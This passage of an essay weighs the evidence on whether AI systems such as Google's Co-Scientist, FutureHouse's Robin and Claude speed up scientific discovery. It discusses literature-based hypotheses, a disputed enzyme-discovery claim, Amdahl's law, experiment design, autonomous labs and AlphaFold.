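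By reading the literature, Lee and Yang identified a gap in what physicists knew and the measurement that would fill it. This work earned them a Nobel Prize within a year, but they could not have read the result of Wu's experiment anywhere. They also missed a clue from 1928, when Richard Cox and colleagues saw an odd asymmetry in electrons from radium that physicists much later attributed to the failure of parity conservation. A machine that had read everything might have noticed it. But attempts to repeat the experiment had given inconsistent results, so even an attentive reader in 1956 would have had trouble telling whether the asymmetry was real or came from a fault in the apparatus.

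### Google's Co-Scientist

LLMs now do this kind of reading on a large scale. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google built from its LLM Gemini. A scientist gives the system a research goal. Some copies of Gemini search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others look for flaws in them. Gemini then compares the hypotheses two at a time in a tournament, picking a winner from each pair. Each hypothesis gets a rating like a chess player's, and the system revises the best ones and enters them again.

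The ratings rose as the system ran longer. This is weak evidence that the ideas improved, because Gemini was also the judge. The researchers therefore asked biomedical experts to rank four AI systems' answers to 11 research questions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would have given each system an average of about 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

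The laboratory tests are more informative. The team had Co-Scientist look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs, and gave oncologists its top 30 candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The oncologists chose five. Three of these (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, while the other two did little. Some evidence already supported using each of the three against leukaemia, so none was a new idea. Doctors had tried binimetinib on its own in patients whose leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment, with limited success. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but tests on cells in a dish can't show whether that would work.

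The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and only one, KIRA6, had much effect. KIRA6 is a research chemical and not an approved medicine, and earlier researchers had already studied the protein it blocks in leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues measured the concentration that inhibited each type of cell by half:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6, in nanomoles per litre |
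|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (comparison cells without leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Co-Scientist found a reason in the literature to try KIRA6 against leukaemia, and experiments narrowed the drug's possible use to one or perhaps two of the four types of leukaemia cell tested. KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to it as the comparison cells, which is promising. But HL-60 cells needed about five times the concentration that inhibited the comparison cells, and MOLM-13 cells about ten times, so a dose high enough to treat those leukaemias might do more harm than good.

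Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Two were synergistic in both types of leukaemia cell the team tested, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts selected three of its proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown pieces of liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

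### A discovery that was partly in print

The best-known result from Co-Scientist concerns how pieces of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs spread between species. Viruses called phages infect bacteria by attaching with a tail and injecting DNA from a shell. A cf-PICI can make its own shell but not a tail, and it can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had got into so many species. They found by experiment that the shells pick up tails from different phages, and each kind of tail fits different bacteria.

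Before publishing this, they gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which let them enter more species. Gottweis and colleagues write that the system reached this hypothesis independently, and it certainly had no access to the unpublished experiments.

But the title of a 2023 paper by Penadés and his colleagues said that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. *New Scientist* reported that the researchers had given this paper to Co-Scientist. At the time, they thought that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage in the same cell, and they later discovered that it could also use tails released by other cells. So Co-Scientist had to extend a known mechanism to more species of phage, which may have been easier for a machine that ignored the supposed restriction.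 Penadés said that everything had been published in separate bits, and that the system put them together.

On that account, Co-Scientist's hypothesis is a good example of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. It is less impressive than working out the mechanism from nothing, but it could still have saved the researchers a lot of time if they had asked Co-Scientist at the beginning. They would then have had to test the hypothesis, along with any rivals on the list. Only the experiments at Imperial showed that Co-Scientist's first choice was right. The researchers had also chosen a question they knew had an answer, whereas somebody starting a project doesn't know whether the papers contain enough to answer the question.

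### Robin and the ageing eye

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built a system that reads papers and also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that medicine has missed many connections between published findings. For example, researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on its target, but nobody knew that the same action protects hearing until a laboratory screened large numbers of drugs ten years later. Such histories show that useful connections can go unnoticed for years, but not how many equally plausible connections would have failed, because people don't write histories of the failures.

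The team asked Robin for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten possible causes. It proposed helping the cells behind the retina swallow and digest waste from the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 existing drugs and other compounds. The researchers tested the five it ranked highest. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis.

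The team traced this idea to Robin's search, which had found a single paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in cells from human donors. Other papers reported that phagocytosis is impaired in people with the disease. Together these findings form the kind of chain that Swanson looked for, although the first paper had already reported almost the whole experiment.

Robin next suggested measuring which genes the drug switches on. Its analysis showed that *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, became three times as active. This finding came from new data rather than the literature. Robin also proposed more drugs based on the first results, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, a different eye disease.

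People chose the disease, performed all the experiments, and wrote the instructions for the data analysis, which depended heavily on experts getting them right. Robin had recommended testing the cells on fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Their result therefore shows that the cells swallowed more beads, and somebody still needs to test whether they would clear real waste from the eye.

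The size of the effect is also uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis to 7.5 times its normal level, while an analysis by humans found an increase to only 1.75 times. Both found an effect, much as the analysts in the SCORE project agreed more often about conclusions than about effect sizes. Ghareeb and colleagues call ripasudil a novel treatment that Robin "identified and validated". But the test lasted about four hours and used cells in a dish, while the disease develops over years. Doctors would need a trial in patients to find out whether ripasudil saves sight.

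### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced a finding that came mainly from DNA databases rather than the text of papers. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the finding "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

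Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) describes a 21-hour search by about 950 Claude agents. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidates, and wrote detailed reports on 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to the gene for one enzyme. The row resembled the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The agent measured the repeats and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that researchers had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim to novelty concerned the repeats and an extra protein. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

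The next piece of evidence also came from old data. In 2022, other researchers published measurements of the RNA that appears when a phage called SA1 infects bacteria. They were not studying ART, but their data showed that infected cells make many short RNAs from the repeats. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found short RNAs again. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* adds that human scientists do all the company's laboratory work.

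Anyone can confirm from the databases that the repeats exist, and two sets of measurements show that cells copy them into RNA. Nobody at Anthropic has yet shown that the enzyme works, that it uses those RNAs, or what the system does for the phage. Claude's comparison with CRISPR suggests what to test, but similar-looking DNA can have a different function. The work was a preprint that no journal had reviewed.

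A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and in 2023 was named a co-inventor on a patent filing that included them. His group used Claude to write code and draft papers, and in the process gave it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes. The group had also analysed the same 2022 RNA data about a year before the announcement and had shared its findings with Claude.

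Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others in the field had known about Mestre's work for years. The Irish Times also reports that Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five example enzymes but had not published their exact prompts.

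Mestre does not claim to have proof that his work reached the model. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he now finds it more plausible that people at Anthropic knew more, and guided the search more, than the announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the preprint were senior molecular biologists. Both groups may also have noticed the same pattern independently, since they were searching similar databases for the same kind of enzyme.

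The repeats exist regardless of who noticed them first, but if the model had learned of them from Mestre's drafts, the search would be much weaker evidence of what Claude can discover. Anthropic could help settle whether it did by publishing the prompts and the agents' full records, as Mossel recommends.

An LLM that checks for novelty by searching the literature can show at most that nobody has published a description of a system. Mestre's colleagues knew about the enzymes from conversations with him, and the Imperial biologists knew about the phage tails before their paper came out.

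### Recipes for new materials

Chemists have published instructions for making a great many materials, so a program could plausibly learn from them how to make new ones. Between 2016 and 2019, Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley and its collaborators used software to extract 31,782 recipes for making materials by heating powders together and 35,675 for making them in solution.

Wenhao Sun, who had taken part in this work, later reviewed the collection with Nicholas David. They concluded that models trained on it would be of limited use for predicting how to make new materials. The software often failed to recover a complete recipe. In an early version of the powder collection, it obtained a balanced chemical equation from only 28% of the relevant paragraphs. The recipes were also too similar, because chemists had made popular materials many times, usually in the usual way for each. As elsewhere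 in chemistry, most failed attempts were missing.

The unusual recipes were more valuable. The researchers read them by hand and came up with new hypotheses about how powders react and which starting ingredients to choose. When they tested these hypotheses in the laboratory, the results supported them. A collection of recipes can therefore be too repetitive to train a good predictor but still contain a few unusual ones that suggest what to try next.

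### Missing comparisons

Three successes out of five for the leukaemia drugs would be impressive only if few drugs inhibit leukaemia cells in a dish. If one drug in 20 did so, five drugs picked at random would include at least three successes about once in 860 attempts. If one in three did so, this would happen about 21% of the time. Many substances harm cells at a high enough dose, so the details of the test matter a great deal.

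Neither Google's team nor FutureHouse's tested randomly chosen drugs for comparison. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's written hypotheses with those of other LLMs and with experts' best guesses, but an LLM did most of the judging. They didn't compare Co-Scientist's drugs in the laboratory with those a simpler program chose, such as one that counts shared words as Arrowsmith does. Oncologists also deserve part of the credit for the three successes, because they picked five drugs from the list of 30.

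The failures are harder to count. By February 2025 people had given Co-Scientist 203 research goals, but the paper reports laboratory results for only three biomedical problems. Ghareeb and colleagues published Robin's hypotheses for ten more diseases without testing them. Press accounts of Anthropic's search focus on one of the 20 candidates that Claude rated most promising. Laboratory work is expensive and researchers start with what looks best, so this is not dishonest. But readers who see mainly the successes cannot work out a success rate, and readers of the antidepressant journals had the same problem.

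A fairer test would compare 30 drugs that an LLM recommends, 30 that a word-counting program recommends and 30 approved drugs chosen at random. Researchers would put the drugs in coded tubes, so that the people testing them didn't know which list each came from, and publish all 90 results. If the LLM's list produced three times as many successes as the random list, a laboratory could expect to find the same number of useful drugs with a third of the tests. If the word-counting program did equally well, the laboratory could save the cost of the LLM.

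## Fast thinking and slow experiments

Premise 4 is Kelly's point that collecting missing observations takes time, however fast anyone thinks. How much this slows science depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for experiments, and on whether a better thinker could manage with fewer or quicker ones.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a job that the processors can share. The same arithmetic works for research. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

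1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 30 of them for thinking and 70 for experiments. A machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast does the thinking in about five hours, but the experiments still take 70 weeks, so the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. If thinking takes 90 of the 100 weeks, it goes about 10 times as fast.

| Share of the project spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
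|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Moderna's covid vaccine is an extreme example. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's design about two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An AI that had designed it instantly would have saved about two days. But the design relied on years of earlier research, which an AI might also have shortened.

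Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests drawing a pie chart of what is holding a project back. He divides the causes into five overlapping categories, one of which is the need for deep intelligence, and thinks that something else is the main obstacle in many problems. Nobody has good figures for the sizes of the slices, which surely differ between fields.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, which suits a computer program better than a research project. If better thinking let the researchers skip half their experiments, the 100-week project would take 35 weeks instead of 70.

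### Choosing better experiments

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, all are equally likely to be the one, and each test takes two weeks. A chemist who tests them one by one will need about 512 tests on average, which takes nearly 20 years. But the chemist could mix half of the compounds and test the mixture. If the bacteria die, the mixture contains the compound, and otherwise the other half does. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests find the compound in 20 weeks, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

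The chemist can run all ten tests at once by numbering the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writing each number as ten binary digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the bacteria die in a mixture, the corresponding digit of the effective compound's number is 1, and if they survive, it is 0. The ten results together therefore identify the compound. Better thinking alone has cut the job from 20 years to two weeks.

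But no strategy can always tell 1,024 compounds apart with fewer than ten error-free yes-or-no results, because nine results have only 512 possible patterns. A measurement with more possible outcomes, such as reading a whole DNA sequence, can provide more information. Prior knowledge also helps. If the literature justified a 50% probability for one of the compounds, the chemist could test that one alone first and would need only about six tests on average. An AI that knew the literature could therefore save many experiments.

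More tests are needed if some results are wrong. A yes-or-no test that is right 80% of the time provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so the chemist would need at least 36 of them to be nearly certain. The mixtures can also give a misleading answer if more than one compound works. If compounds 5 and 6 both kill the bacterium, the ten results point to compound 7, and only another test would show that compound 7 is useless. Many other questions, such as what causes ageing, can't be answered this way because nobody knows how to test half of the possible causes together in a mouse.

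*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a general rule for choosing the next experiment. In simplified form, the rule is to pick the one with the highest score:

score = expected usefulness of the result + *η* × expected information − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk

The numbers *η*, *λ* and *κ* set how much information, cost and risk matter. In the chemist's problem, testing a single compound gives only about 0.011 bits on average, because the result is nearly always no. Testing a mixture of half the compounds gives one bit, about 90 times as much.

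Machines have chosen experiments in this way for two decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Its software represented competing hypotheses in logic and picked experiments that would distinguish between them. The robot did the experiments, and the software then revised each hypothesis's probability. In 2004 the team reported that this method cost about a hundredth as much as picking experiments at random, but performed only about as well as people did.

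The same problem affects more recent estimates. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories in which software chooses each experiment based on the results so far and robots carry it out. It compared how many experiments the software and some other strategy needed to reach the same result. The median saving was sixfold, and it tended to be larger when there were more ingredients and settings to adjust.

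If a sixfold saving applied to the 70 weeks of experiments in the 100-week project, and thinking were also 1,000 times faster, the project would run about 8.5 times faster. But most of the studies simulated the search using tables of old results, and the most common comparison was with random choices. A good chemist would probably beat random choice too, so the saving over a good chemist could be much smaller.

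Choosing experiments well can save materials without saving time. Suppose each experiment takes a week. A laboratory with 60 reactors could run 60 randomly chosen experiments in one week, but ten well-chosen experiments would take ten weeks if each depends on the result of the one before.

### Running experiments at the same time

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's essay, lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run experiments faster, make them more efficient, run many at once, and choose the most useful. One machine it mentions tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each. The essay describes a hypothetical scenario with warehouses full of such machines and an AI that learns as much from ten experiments as a lesser intelligence would from a thousand. It also suggests that people may not need to understand ageing completely to defeat it, because repairing the damage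 faster than it builds up might be enough.

These are good objections to the idea that experimentation has a fixed speed, but running tests at the same time produces more answers without shortening the wait for any of them. A laboratory mouse lives for about two and a half years, so finding out whether a drug extends its life takes roughly that long with ten mice or ten thousand. Five such experiments, each depending on the one before, would take more than a decade.

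Adding subjects sometimes shortens the wait. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 78 of 1,455 patients on encainide, flecainide or placebo died over an average of ten months. If the death rate was steady, a trial with ten times as many patients could have recorded as many deaths in one month, but it would have missed any harm that takes a year to appear. Moderna gave its vaccine or a placebo to about 30,000 volunteers while the virus was spreading quickly, so enough of them caught covid within months to show that the vaccine worked. Money, organisation and a high infection rate made that trial fast, and an AI could help with the organisation.

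Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about, such as a chemical in the blood that is linked to ageing. The number of extra heartbeats was one such measure, but the drugs that reduced it killed people. Researchers have to compare a quick measure with the slow outcome before they can trust it, but they may then be able to use it in many later experiments.

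### Autonomous laboratories

Robots can do much of the human labour in an experiment. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, run by Gerbrand Ceder, whose group also collected the published recipes for new materials. Its robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays all night, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. According to the article, the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The robots can't always restart themselves when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, so a graduate student may have to fix the problem remotely.

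Interpreting the results has been a more serious difficulty. In 2023 Ceder's team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. The ovens and X-ray machines had worked, but that wasn't enough to show what the robots had made. A laboratory that works 100 times as fast can also make mistakes that much faster unless its checking improves.

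Most experiments are harder to automate than heating powders. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford University, says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) that automation mostly works for some chemistry experiments and that animal experiments are much harder. In an interview with R&D World, Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory software company Benchling, divides experiments roughly into thirds: those repetitive enough to automate in-house, those better sent to a contractor, and one-off tests that may never repay the cost of automating them. The same article cites a survey in which only 1% of life-science professionals said AI was valuable in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material.

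Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that even a perfect robot has to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to react, although the company is investing in automated laboratories. It describes these laboratories as expensive, early in development and suited only to some fields, but wants governments to pay for more because it expects AI to produce ideas faster than people can test them.

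### Simulation and AlphaFold

Simulation could avoid the wait. Engineers already design bridges by calculation rather than by trial and error. *Think Twice* argues that once somebody has verified a model against reality, an AI could run it millions of times faster than the real thing and learn from the results. Simulation works for bridges because engineers know the relevant physical laws and have measured how strong steel is.

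A simulation of a living cell may run much slower than the cell itself. Programs that follow individual atoms usually advance by about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, because longer steps make the calculation inaccurate. Simulating one second therefore takes 500 trillion steps. At a million steps per second, about the best that special-purpose computers have managed for one small protein in water, that would take 16 years. Faster computers and approximations would help, though Kelly's point about checking simulations would still apply.

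Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the order of the building blocks in its chain, using patterns learned from data instead of following every atom. Measuring one shape with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The AlphaFold database contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which would cost about $20 trillion to measure at that price. Demis Hassabis compared the achievement to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", as quoted in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

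AlphaFold is probably the best evidence that computation can replace experiments on a large scale. But Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists had measured over half a century. At $100,000 each, those would have cost $17 billion. Biologists also relied on experiments to know how far to trust the predictions. In a 2020 competition, the organisers compared them with measured structures that had been kept secret. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists can save measurements for the doubtful parts.

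AlphaFold is consistent with the premise that reasoning adds no observations, but it makes the strong version of Kelly's argument look even weaker. It provides more than a thousand predictions for every measured structure in its training data, and many of them are accurate enough to use. This was possible because there was a large, reliable archive of answers to the same question about different proteins. No such archive exists for whether drugs slow ageing in people. Knowing a protein's shape can help a chemist design a drug, but it doesn't show whether patients who take the drug will live longer.

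Several groups are trying to do for cells what AlphaFold did for proteins. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls virtual cell models a new frontier and says they aim to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes without laboratory work. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well several models predicted the effects of altering genes, and none did better than very simple formulas, such as adding up the effects of altering each gene separately. More data and better models may change that.

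### Experiments on software

AI research is a partial exception to Premise 4 because its subject is software. An experiment on a computer program can take seconds, and a machine can do all of it. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* roughly guesses that half of the progress in AI over five years came from better software rather than more computing power. It argues that if AI could do all of this research, software might improve perhaps ten times as fast.

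The presentation also discusses several obstacles that could prevent this: good ideas may get harder to find, developers may have to train each new model from scratch, and some experiments need a great deal of computing. If a training run takes three months and each design depends on the last, a laboratory can try only four designs a year, however quickly its researchers think of them. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but they still need some large runs to see whether the results carry over. The presentation concludes that none of these obstacles is decisive.

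In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The preprint *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four co-authors, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution almost immediately and at negligible cost, so AI systems can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best.

This also affects how quickly an AI could get better at biology through trial and error. If checking a proof takes a minute, one computer can grade about half a million proofs in a year. A mouse-lifespan experiment would not produce a single result in that time. A faster AI could make better use of the biological results it gets, but it would still have far fewer of them to learn from than graded proofs.

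### What scientists reported in 2026

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues presented some of the first broad evidence on how AI is affecting research. They analysed about 15 million conversations and other interactions with Google's Gemini, listed more than 2,600 specialised AI models such as AlphaFold, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and most put that time into more research. Doing 40 hours of work in 33 means working about 1.2 times as fast.

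Hall reports that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's work.

These answers are roughly what Amdahl's law predicts if AI speeds up reading, coding and writing more than laboratory work. But the survey doesn't show how much faster science has become. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People can also misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The survey also had no comparison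 group of similar scientists without AI, which would have helped rule out other causes of a growing backlog, such as lost funding.

Most of the authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and both have an interest in AI looking useful to scientists. The finding about bottlenecks is less flattering to AI, which makes it somewhat more credible. But Google DeepMind also uses the shortage of testing to argue for public spending on automated laboratories and AI access, so the finding isn't entirely against the company's interests.

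A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily better. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the hypotheses' quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. If a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year, having 600 to choose from instead of 60 helps only if somebody can pick a better 50, which requires good forecasts. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so few of the extra ideas may be surprising.

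### Predictions about the pace of science

The economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, in October 2026 that he expects a golden age of science, because people can now create more researchers by building data centres, and these researchers can read the whole literature without decades of training. He also expects AI to nearly eliminate the delay between an experimental result and the theory that explains it. His example is Watson and Crick, who took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once the necessary data existed.

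However, Smith also writes that the theoretical part of the cycle is typically short. If theory takes one year out of every five, eliminating it makes research only 1.25 times faster. His case is therefore stronger where AI helps people choose experiments or work on many questions at once. In one of his examples, thousands of OpenAI's agents searched a large collection of measurements from mouse brains for leads on brain disease. The researchers estimated that the analysis would have taken people between several months and a year. The results help researchers decide which experiments to do next.

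In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tries to separate what intelligence can speed up from what it can't. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that more intelligence may add little to a project that lacks something else, just as more pilots add little to an air force with too few planes. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He agrees with Kelly that particle physicists lack data and might not do much better if they were superintelligent, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

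Even so, Amodei predicts that AI could give biology 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If AI only made thinking faster, a tenfold speed-up would require thinking to take up at least 90% of the time, by Amdahl's law, which is hard to believe for biology. But he expects AI to also direct experiments and invent better ways of doing them. He thinks that a few discoveries, mostly new tools such as genome sequencing, account for more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often.

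Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, which he writes was known in bacteria from the 1980s, though biologists took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Some of that time was surely wasted, but not all of it. When Japanese scientists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, no evidence linked them to viruses. In 2005 biologists reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which they could see only because enough viruses had been sequenced by then. An experiment in 2007 showed that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 scientists showed that they could direct one of its enzymes to cut chosen DNA. A better thinker might have shortened the gaps between these steps, but could not have gone straight from the first to the last by reading.

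Critics have attacked Amodei from both sides. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought him too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. A quicker experiment may be possible even if no one has thought of it. That makes the limit on speed uncertain, but it doesn't give us a way to test a lifespan drug in a week.

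In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that AI could help individual scientists and still harm science as a whole. The number of papers has grown exponentially, but they see no matching growth in progress. If scientists' ability to check and absorb new work limits progress, producing papers faster won't help and could make things worse. They had previously collected evidence of leakage, an error in which researchers accidentally test a program on information it had access to during training. Leakage affected 294 papers in 17 fields and made the programs look better at prediction than they were.

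The argument about slowing science is about institutions, which can change. Journals could demand better checks, and AI could help carry them out. But the argument still matters because a simple calculation of time saved leaves out the time lost to false findings. If an AI helps a laboratory publish one in half the time, other scientists may spend years trying to build on it.
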